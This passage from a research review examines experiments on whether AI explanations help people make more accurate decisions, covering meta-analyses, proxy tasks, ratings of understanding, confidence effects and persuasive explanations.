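| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may simply be that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and still match the better of the two, while someone who is worse falls behind by ignoring it. But ignoring the AI can't explain the rise from 81% to 90% on the bird task, so those participants must have used its advice selectively.

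AI explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less time on explanations and more on how to divide a task between a person and an AI. But their evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, because many of the results with and without explanations came from different experiments, with different tasks, people and AIs. Explanations could also help in some conditions and hurt in others, which would average out to no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such patterns.

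### Learning the correct answer after each case

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think that outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after they have given theirs, is one factor that matters. They reanalysed the 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice or feedback. Only ten included any conditions with feedback.

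The table shows how people and AI together compared with the better of the two, in the conditions where the AI gave explanations.

| Condition | Number of results | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear evidence that feedback made a difference. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, someone judging reviews might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it highlights praise from the first sentence, and start to distrust it in those cases.

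None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that gave it could explain the difference. The supplement to the preprint by Berger and colleagues lists the ten studies, and only four of them combined feedback with explanations. One of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used an AI about as good as people. That makes complementary performance easier to achieve, with or without feedback.

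Berger and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for other features of the studies, such as the type of task, one at a time. Feedback was still associated with better results in all 12 analyses. This is reassuring, but no adjustment can reliably separate feedback from everything else that sets four studies apart.

The reanalysis also does not show that explanations with feedback are better than advice alone with feedback. Everyone in the Bansal experiment got feedback, and explanations still brought no clear benefit. In another of the four studies, Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Schemmer and colleagues report that explanations brought no additional benefit over the AI's predictions in that study either.

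The reanalysis suggests that people who saw explanations without feedback usually did worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. Feedback is a promising way to improve on that. To test it, researchers could give everyone AI advice, assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and compare their accuracy once they have had time to learn. If Berger and colleagues are right, adding explanations to the advice should improve accuracy more in the groups with feedback.

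Berger and colleagues found some direct evidence that people learn during an experiment. In three datasets that recorded people's answers trial by trial, people came to follow a better AI more closely when they had useful information to learn from, though they may not have become better at recognising its mistakes.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. Practising on old cases with known outcomes could give her some of that feedback before she starts using the AI.

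### What a designer can learn from an average

The pooled estimate is a sensible first guess for someone designing an AI system. Adding highlights or similar cases to an AI's answer will probably change people's accuracy by about a point or less, so anyone who promises a gain of ten points should have evidence from a task much like the designer's.

The average is much less useful for predicting the effect of a particular system. The interval around it describes uncertainty about the average, while a prediction interval shows how widely the true effect may vary from one setting to another. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would range from about six points worse to seven points better. Haag's larger set of studies implies a narrower range, from roughly −0.35 to 0.5, if all the comparisons were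 about equally precise.

Haag found that five of the 68 comparisons produced most of the variation. Removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, so the average does not depend on a few extreme results. But the explanations in those five could have suited their tasks unusually well or badly, and a designer would want to know why.

The hotel and beer reviews are a small example of the problem. Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of highlights at ten points for hotel reviews and minus one for beer reviews. The average, 4.5 points, is a bad prediction for either task.

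A designer can also run a trial with the people who will use the system. The trial should include a group that sees only the AI's predictions, and enough cases in which the AI is wrong. A trial of 20 typical cases would contain about one error if the AI is right 95% of the time, which is too few to show whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

If the AI is clearly better than its users, changing who decides which cases may improve accuracy more than adding explanations. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI that outperformed them scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone, a gap six times the average gain that Haag found from explanations.

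But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and in many jobs some mistakes do much more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat, when that person prevents rare but very harmful errors. Likewise, an explanation that helped doctors avoid ten false alarms but made them miss two more tumours would raise their accuracy, yet most hospitals would be right not to use it.

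## When people's ratings of an explanation fail to predict their decisions

Finding out whether an explanation improves decisions takes a carefully designed trial. Asking people whether they trust an explanation or feel that they understand it is much quicker. Another shortcut is a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the real task, in which people typically read an explanation and guess what the AI will answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether the explanation that does best on these measures is also the one that most improves people's actual decisions.

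### How much fat is on the plate?

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of food. Each question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly. Participants who saw explanations of its answers got one kind for 12 plates and a second kind for the other 12.

One kind of explanation showed four plates of food that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, and was meant to work like a set of rules. For example, someone who knows that bacon is fatty can work out what the AI should conclude about a plate of bacon. Both kinds could reveal the AI's mistakes. The similar plates showed that it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. For another plate, the ingredient list included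 avocados and bacon, but the photograph showed apples and beets.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and guessed what the AI would answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer and 65 saw its answer with an explanation.

People without help got 46% right, no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy rose to 68% when they saw the AI's answer alone. It was 74% when they also saw an explanation, which is about what they would have scored by copying the AI. The six-point gain from explanations was statistically significant, but the test treated every answer as independent, although only 19 people gave all the answers in the group that saw only the AI's answer. Explanations could also have raised accuracy by persuading people to follow the AI more often.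 With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it 12 points more often adds six points of accuracy.

### Where the rankings disagreed

The table compares the two kinds of explanation. Trust and mental demand are on five-point scales.

| Experiment | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer | Trust | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Guessing the AI's answer | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
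| Guessing the AI's answer | Mental demand | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Guessing the AI's answer | Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision | Trust | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Making the decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made the decisions trusted and preferred ingredient lists. Yet the people making decisions followed only 37% of the AI's wrong advice when they saw similar plates, compared with 52% when they saw ingredient lists. A designer who went by their ratings would have chosen the ingredient lists.

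The guessing scores would have misled the designer in another way, by making the two kinds of explanation look interchangeable. People guessed equally well with both, even on the plates where the AI was wrong (40% and 41%). The guesses were not very good either. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%. The guessers' ratings did favour the explanation that exposed more mistakes, but with only two options, that could easily be a coincidence.

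Each person saw only three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point difference in catching mistakes amounts to less than half a mistake per person. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the results are less likely to be due to chance.

Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was usually right. The formula gives 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74% for similar plates and 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 73% for ingredient lists. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, ingredient lists would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. So the ratings were a bad guide to which explanation helped people catch the AI's errors, but with a better AI, the higher-rated explanation might also have been the one that gave higher overall accuracy.

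Ratings also agreed with accuracy in that both were higher when people saw explanations. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26).

### Why guessing the AI's answer is a different job

In the proxy task, the explanation is the main clue to what the AI will answer, so people have to study it. In the decision task, the AI's answer is on the screen, and people can accept or reject it without reading the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid mental effort unless something forces or motivates them to make it. The learning experiments by Gajos and Mamykina fit this argument, since people learned more when they saw the AI's explanation without its answer.

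Effort might also explain why the preferences switched. The guessers had to work through every explanation, and 61% of them said that the ingredient lists took more thinking, so they may have preferred the similar plates because these were easier. People making decisions could skip a demanding list and accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this happened, and add that an explanation that takes more thought may make the AI seem more competent. But they asked only the guessers about mental demand, so both ideas are speculative. The experiments also differed in that only the guessers could see the true fat content.

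Similar plates may have exposed more mistakes because a photograph is easier to compare with other photographs than with a list of words. That would fit Fok and Weld's argument about checking.

In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as the guessers had. One said that, because of the pictures, "I knew that it had data backing it up". Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made people pay attention to the explanations, much as the proxy task did. This is possible, but eight out of 11 is close to an even split. Many of the 11 also said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers when shown these plates, the reverse of the online result.

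Proxy tasks are still useful for testing whether people can anticipate what an AI will do. Buçinca and colleagues also concede that realistic experiments take time and money, and that requiring one for every new method could slow the field down. They want researchers to work out why the two kinds of test give different results, so that they can use cheap tests to predict the results of expensive ones.

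### The illusion of explanatory depth

Ratings of understanding have a problem that psychologists documented long before most work on explainable AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the subject, sets out the procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
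2. They rated their understanding of all 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

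One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Another is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they understand how the parts interact. Many AI explanations do little more than name the parts, by listing the features that mattered.

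*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. A model predicted how likely each borrower was to default, and a table of 16 borrowers used SHAP to show how much each feature had raised the predicted risk (in red) or lowered it (in blue). Participants could also look up other borrowers, or invent one, and see what the model predicted.

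A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale after each step. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew which features matter more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they knew how much each value matters and how the features interact.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
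|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Ratings fell from their peak to the end by 0.87 points in the study with a moderator and 1.11 points in the online study. In these studies, 63% and 72% of people, respectively, gave a lower rating at the end than after exploring the explanations.

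The online group's final rating was lower than the 4.33 it had reported before seeing any explanation. The explanations may still have taught people something. Nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions, and ratings might have fallen just as far without explanations.

Part of the final drop in ratings may be a reaction to a hard test. People got 2.85 of the eight questions right with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Six of the questions asked them to place a prediction in one of five bands, so a near miss counted as wrong. But the people with a moderator had already lowered their ratings after writing their explanations, before taking any test, which is the pattern Rozenblit and Keil found.

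Writing an explanation made little difference online, where people spent 6.7 minutes on it, compared with 10.9 minutes when a moderator was present. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects the illusion of understanding only when people are willing to make the effort. The online participants were also a different group, so the lack of a moderator may not fully explain the weaker effect.

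It is also unclear how much a lower rating reflects a person's knowledge of that topic. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that people lower their ratings even after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. Some of the drop may therefore be general modesty from trying to explain anything difficult.

Six of the participants who had a moderator thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the illusion arises with AI explanations. SHAP gives each feature of each borrower a single number, which hides how features affect one another. Participants turned several of these numbers into rules of thumb, for instance that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. These rules sometimes left out another feature that mattered, such as gender.

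The test was a proxy task, since people had to predict the model's output. The results show that they overrated their understanding of the model, but not that this would have led them to make worse lending decisions.

### Ratings and accuracy in the same experiment

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared many kinds of explanation. They gave 286 online workers 14 short stories about imaginary people, each with a multiple-choice question about what the person would do or prefer. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and its suggestion was wrong for five of the stories. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with percentages (either the probability of each answer or the share of experts who chose it), or with one of five kinds of explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and those for wrong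 suggestions supported the wrong answer.

At the end, people filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how clear and usable the help had been, with possible scores from 30 to 210. The average score was 177 for counterfactuals, 172 for similar cases, 158 for the suggestion alone and 145 for probabilities. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than the suggestion alone. But neither accuracy nor how often people followed the assistant differed significantly between the groups. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of several points, so some kinds of explanation may still be better than others.

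Across all participants, questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.15), accounting for about 2% of its variation. The scores correlated much more strongly with a separate rating of trust (0.56).

Even 0.15 may be an overestimate. People filled in the questionnaire after seeing the correct answer to each question and a running total of their score, so some may have rated the explanations highly because they knew they had done well.

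Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. In *Why not both?* (2025), researchers in Edinburgh asked 112 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $100,000 a year. One group saw only the model's prediction. Two others also saw information about how reliable the model was, in different amounts. A fourth saw all of that plus an explanation of which features had influenced the prediction. People rated how well they understood the model after each answer and took a test on the model at the end.

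People who saw only predictions felt they understood the model about as well as people who saw explanations, but they did worse when tested. Asked which feature had most influenced one prediction, 64% of the explanation group answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups. Guessing should have produced a few correct answers, so the question probably had a tempting wrong option. The explanation group had also passed a short quiz on reading the charts, which may have removed less careful people. Still, it also did better than the prediction-only group at predicting the model's output and at saying what would change it.

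The Edinburgh researchers think that people who see a bare prediction assume the model reasons as they do. The groups that saw the model's confidence but no explanation rated their understanding lower, perhaps because the percentages reminded them that the model could be wrong.

The explanations improved understanding, but they did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions beyond what they achieved with the reliability information. The explanation group was also no better at spotting the model's errors in the test.

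### What ratings are good for

People may refuse to use a system they dislike, however accurate it is. *Why not both?* cites research by Ashoori and Weisz suggesting that, when the stakes are high, people may dismiss a model entirely if they can't see how it reaches its decisions. Buçinca and colleagues also defend ratings of trust and preference as useful, since they may predict whether people will pay attention to the AI at all. They want researchers to collect these ratings alongside measures of performance, not in place of them.

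Ease of use matters too. If two kinds of explanation lead to equally good decisions, a nurse who has to read 60 in a shift is better off with the less tiring kind. Researchers might be able to identify it from her ratings of mental demand, but not from a count of correct answers.

High trust is a doubtful goal by itself, because people may trust a bad system. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when the explanations hid its bias as when they revealed it. Trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour. When people in the Edinburgh study changed their answer to match the model's, they rated their reliance on it 66% higher than on other trials, but their trust in it only 8% higher.

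The claim that ratings measure acceptance also needs better evidence. The people in the nutrition experiment said which AI they would rather use, but none of them had to choose one and keep using it. The Edinburgh researchers suggest following people over a longer period to see whether explanations make them keep using a model. A company could do this fairly easily by letting its staff switch the explanations off and recording who does.

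## Revealing the answer first and the explanation second

Trial confidence concerns the person's own answer, unlike ratings of trust, and an explanation might raise it without improving the answer. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of the AI's answer on people's confidence from the effect of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues did this in the first of their three experiments by showing people the AI's answer first and the explanation one step later.

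### Three looks at the same puzzle

Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of patterns with one pattern missing, and people chose the missing pattern from eight options. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 puzzles each, in three steps:

1. They answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
2. They saw the AI's answer and could change both their own answer and their rating.
3. They saw an explanation and could change both again.

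The explanation was a written argument from the language model Claude 3.7 in one block of puzzles and a heatmap in the other. Everyone had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

| Step | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose by nearly 13 points when they saw the AI's answer and hardly changed when they then saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed until they saw the explanation. Both increases were statistically significant, but confidence rose by only 0.2 points, equivalent to everyone moving up one point on one puzzle in five.

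Each participant answered the same puzzle before and after seeing the explanation. Comparing a person's own answers cancels out differences in skill or confidence that could arise by chance between separate groups, so a small experiment can detect effects that would otherwise require many more people. The explanation was the only new information between the second answer and the third.

But the explanation always came with a third look at the puzzle. People may feel surer of an answer because they have had more time with it or have already confirmed it once. To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues would have needed a group that got a third look without an explanation. Confidence did not rise at the second look, which counts slightly against this possibility. However, the second look also brought the AI's answer, which would reassure people who agreed with it and worry people who didn't.

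Cohen and colleagues analysed the 206 trials where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, according to an appendix to the revised paper. If the averages in the table come from those trials, everyone had just learned that the AI disagreed with them. Some of the later rise in confidence could then have come from people feeling more settled once they had made up their minds.

Compared with seeing the AI's answer alone, seeing the explanation as well made people more confident but no more accurate. Compared with having no help, people ended up almost 12 percentage points more accurate and only 0.15 points more confident on a five-point scale. If they were overconfident at the start, the AI's help as a whole may have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but we can't tell because ratings on that scale can't be compared directly with accuracy.

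### Confidence in other experiments

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar design and reported a much larger rise in confidence. Its 28 participants predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came second here too, so practice or a second look could again account for part of the rise in confidence. This was also a proxy task, and people may be more easily persuaded that they understand a model than that they have solved a puzzle.

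Experiments with separate groups avoid the problem of repeated looks, and one of them found no rise in confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports confidence ratings from a fact-checking experiment, apparently the one by Warren and colleagues in which everyone could open the source documents. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its certainty. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise as small as the one on the puzzles, but probably not one as large as the one in the prediction task.

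Showing people how uncertain an AI's answer is can make them less confident in their own. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people rated their confidence in their final answers at an average of 4.25 out of 5 when they saw a language model's response with no information about its uncertainty, 4.09 when they also saw an uncertainty rating, and 3.96 when that rating was more detailed. Designers could include such a rating when they add an explanation to an answer.

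### Puzzles with separate groups

In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave separate groups different kinds of help and showed each group all its help at once. Nothing they added to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy, which was 53.5% with the answer alone, 55.0% with a heatmap, 57.0% with a written explanation and 60.5% with the AI's probability for each option.

Each person solved ten puzzles, so luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The difference between two groups of 20 therefore has a margin of error of about ten points. The true difference would have to be about 14 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Cohen and colleagues say they did no power analysis, the usual way to work out beforehand how many participants an experiment needs.

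When the AI was wrong, people who saw written explanations found the correct answer in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw probabilities. This is the clearest sign that written explanations did harm, but the two groups solved different puzzles with different AIs. Claude provided the answers and written explanations, while DCNet, a neural network, provided the probabilities. Each percentage comes from only four puzzles, and the four Claude got wrong may have been harder.

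### What the revision withdrew

*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, concluded that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI" without reliably improving accuracy. It also concluded that two alternatives worked significantly better than explanations on the puzzles. One was showing the AI's probabilities. The other, which the paper calls selective automation, accepts the AI's answer if its top option leads the next by more than ten percentage points and otherwise keeps the person's answer.

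The revised version has a new title and reports no significant difference among the four groups with AI help, so it no longer supports the claim that probabilities work better than explanations. Selective automation remains only as a benchmark, without a significance test, because no participants worked with it. Cohen and colleagues calculated its 69.5% score afterwards from the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities.

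Those 20 people scored 60.5% by themselves. The rule would have raised their agreement rate from 75.8% to 95.0% and lowered their recovery rate from 37.5% to 31.2%. The nine-point gain would therefore have come mainly from people rejecting fewer right answers, though they would also have missed a few errors they had caught. It is reasonable to test the rule with a new group, but the result so far comes from ten chosen puzzles.

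The word "systematically" was also too strong for the evidence on confidence. Only the first experiment measured trial confidence, so that part of the conclusion was based on 27 people.

The two larger experiments don't support another conclusion in the first version, that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. On the puzzles, people rated the probabilities highest for clarity and trust, and the group that saw them was the most accurate. On the logic questions, the same was true of the written explanations from a language model. The nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is much better evidence that ratings can mislead.

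### Logic questions, where explanations helped

In the third experiment, 80 participants, again in groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six correctly and four incorrectly, so each group gave 120 answers with correct advice and 80 with incorrect advice.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right (of 120) | Correct when the AI was wrong (of 80) | Human accuracy |
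|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 75 (62.5%) | 22 (27.5%) | 48.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 107 (89.2%) | 38 (47.5%) | 72.5% |
| With an expert's written explanation | 82 (68.3%) | 29 (36.2%) | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 66 (55.0%) | 28 (35.0%) | 47.0% |

Weighting the agreement and recovery rates by how often the AI was right and wrong gives the accuracy of the first two groups:

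- **AI's answer:** 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 37.5% + 11.0% = 48.5%
- **AI's answer and explanation:** 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

The 24-point gain is far larger than the ten-point margin of error for groups of this size, so luck is very unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence that people caught more of the AI's mistakes is weaker. If every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the 20-point rise in recovery would run from about 5 to 35 points, but it should be wider because each person gave four of the 80 answers. Cohen and colleagues also print the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. One of the two is probably an error, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery passed its own significance test.

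The comparison group, who saw only the AI's answer, also did surprisingly badly. They rejected 45 of the AI's 120 right answers and scored 11.5 points less than they would have by copying the AI. Much of the explanation's benefit came from making up this shortfall. The group with explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points, but no group worked without AI, so nobody knows whether this was complementary performance. In the pilot for the Bansal experiment, people working alone got 67% of a different set of LSAT questions right.

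### Why written logic might be easier to check

Cohen and colleagues think explanations helped on the logic questions because those questions are already in words. Readers can compare an explanation with the text directly, for example by looking in the passage for a claim the explanation attributes to it. With a visual puzzle, they have to turn sentences into shapes and positions and hold them in mind while looking at the grid. This interpretation agrees with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer.

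Ease of checking can't be the whole reason, though. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and people who read them were significantly less accurate than people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. The questions were equally easy to check in both groups, so something about the explanations must have mattered too.

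One possible reason is how many options the explanations covered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every answer option and showed people its text unedited. A reader who sees a comment on all four options can compare them, and may notice that the case for the AI's choice is weaker than the case for another. A reader who doubts an argument for a single answer has no comments on the other options to compare it with.

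Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested something close to this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that people could not easily check. Participants, 25 in each group, had finished high school. They judged whether a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's very competitive engineering entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were correct.

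| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| With an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| With a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| With the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

When people saw an argument for the AI's answer, they accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones. When they saw arguments for and against it, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

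Their figures don't support the word "only". When an AI is right half the time, accepting more of its answers indiscriminately doesn't improve accuracy, so any gain has to come from better judgement. People who read the model's full reasoning gained as much as people who read both sides. They did so by accepting more right answers, while two-sided explanations also made people more wary of wrong ones. That is preferable when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. All of this is tentative, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and differences of up to 14 points could be due to chance.

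### Explanations written to persuade

If explanations do harm by persuading people, more persuasive explanations should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether strangers earned more than a certain amount, and the others predicted whether students would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o gave them advice that was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions it received.

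One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In a propaganda-style explanation, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The text appeared a word at a time, as it does in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it. After some practice, each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

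Marusich and colleagues found that, contrary to their prediction, more persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more or answer less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations than when they saw only its prediction, but the difference was significant only for the neutral explanations. The propaganda may have put people off, and it also slowed them down.

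Accuracy may have stayed level because people's behaviour changed too little. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it five percentage points more often adds only two points of accuracy, which would be hard to detect even in an experiment of this size. Marusich and colleagues suspect that people also became less discerning, because an analysis they had not planned in advance showed that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that people screening entries to a social-impact competition also followed the AI more when it gave reasons but made no better decisions.

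People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Marusich and colleagues report that explanations did not noticeably affect "calibration", by which they mean how strongly confidence rises with accuracy. This is closer to what psychologists call resolution. People could have become surer of all their answers, right and wrong, without changing this measure.

### Longer explanations and confidence in the AI

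Making an explanation longer is a subtler way to make it persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how an explanation's length affects how likely people think the AI's answer is to be correct. This differs from trial confidence, since someone can doubt the AI's answer and be sure of their own.

The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right. All three are now old, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence.

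People who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would rate the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by overrating the AI.

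In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Different people saw different versions for the same question, so the questions with long explanations were no easier than the others.

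Short explanations made people more confident in answers than no explanation did, and long explanations made them more confident still, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would be more confident in the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

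The wording had a more useful effect. People trusted an answer less when the AI wrote that it was not sure. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the AI's wording always matched its internal probability, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, people's chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one rose from 59% to 69%, and the average gap between their confidence and the AI's accuracy fell from 26 percentage points to 15. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Other cut-offs gave smaller improvements.

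For the exam questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and the better wording did not help them do this. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. A doctor who doubted the AI's answer could ask a colleague or order another test, but the experiment did not allow this.

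## Explanations that made professionals less overconfident

In nearly all the experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer and then decided what to do with it. At work, people may instead have to decide in advance which cases to hand to an AI. To do this well, they need to know which cases they would get wrong themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with professionals that tested whether explanations improve this self-knowledge. In both, people who saw explanations were less overconfident than people who didn't.

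### Estate agents pricing flats

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats in major cities. They saw eight facts about each flat, such as its living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real listing price, and the ten most accurate agents won €50 each.

Every agent read that an AI would predict prices from the same eight facts, and saw its predictions for three example flats. Nobody told the agents how accurate the AI was. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw a general explanation of the AI, with a SHAP chart for each fact showing how that fact usually affected the predicted price. One chart showed that very old and very new buildings raised the prediction, while buildings from the 1960s lowered it. These agents also saw how each fact had contributed to the three example predictions,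 but they got no explanations for the four flats they had to price.

The agents then estimated what percentage of their own predictions would be correct.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score estimate | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Real score | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Estimation gap | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |

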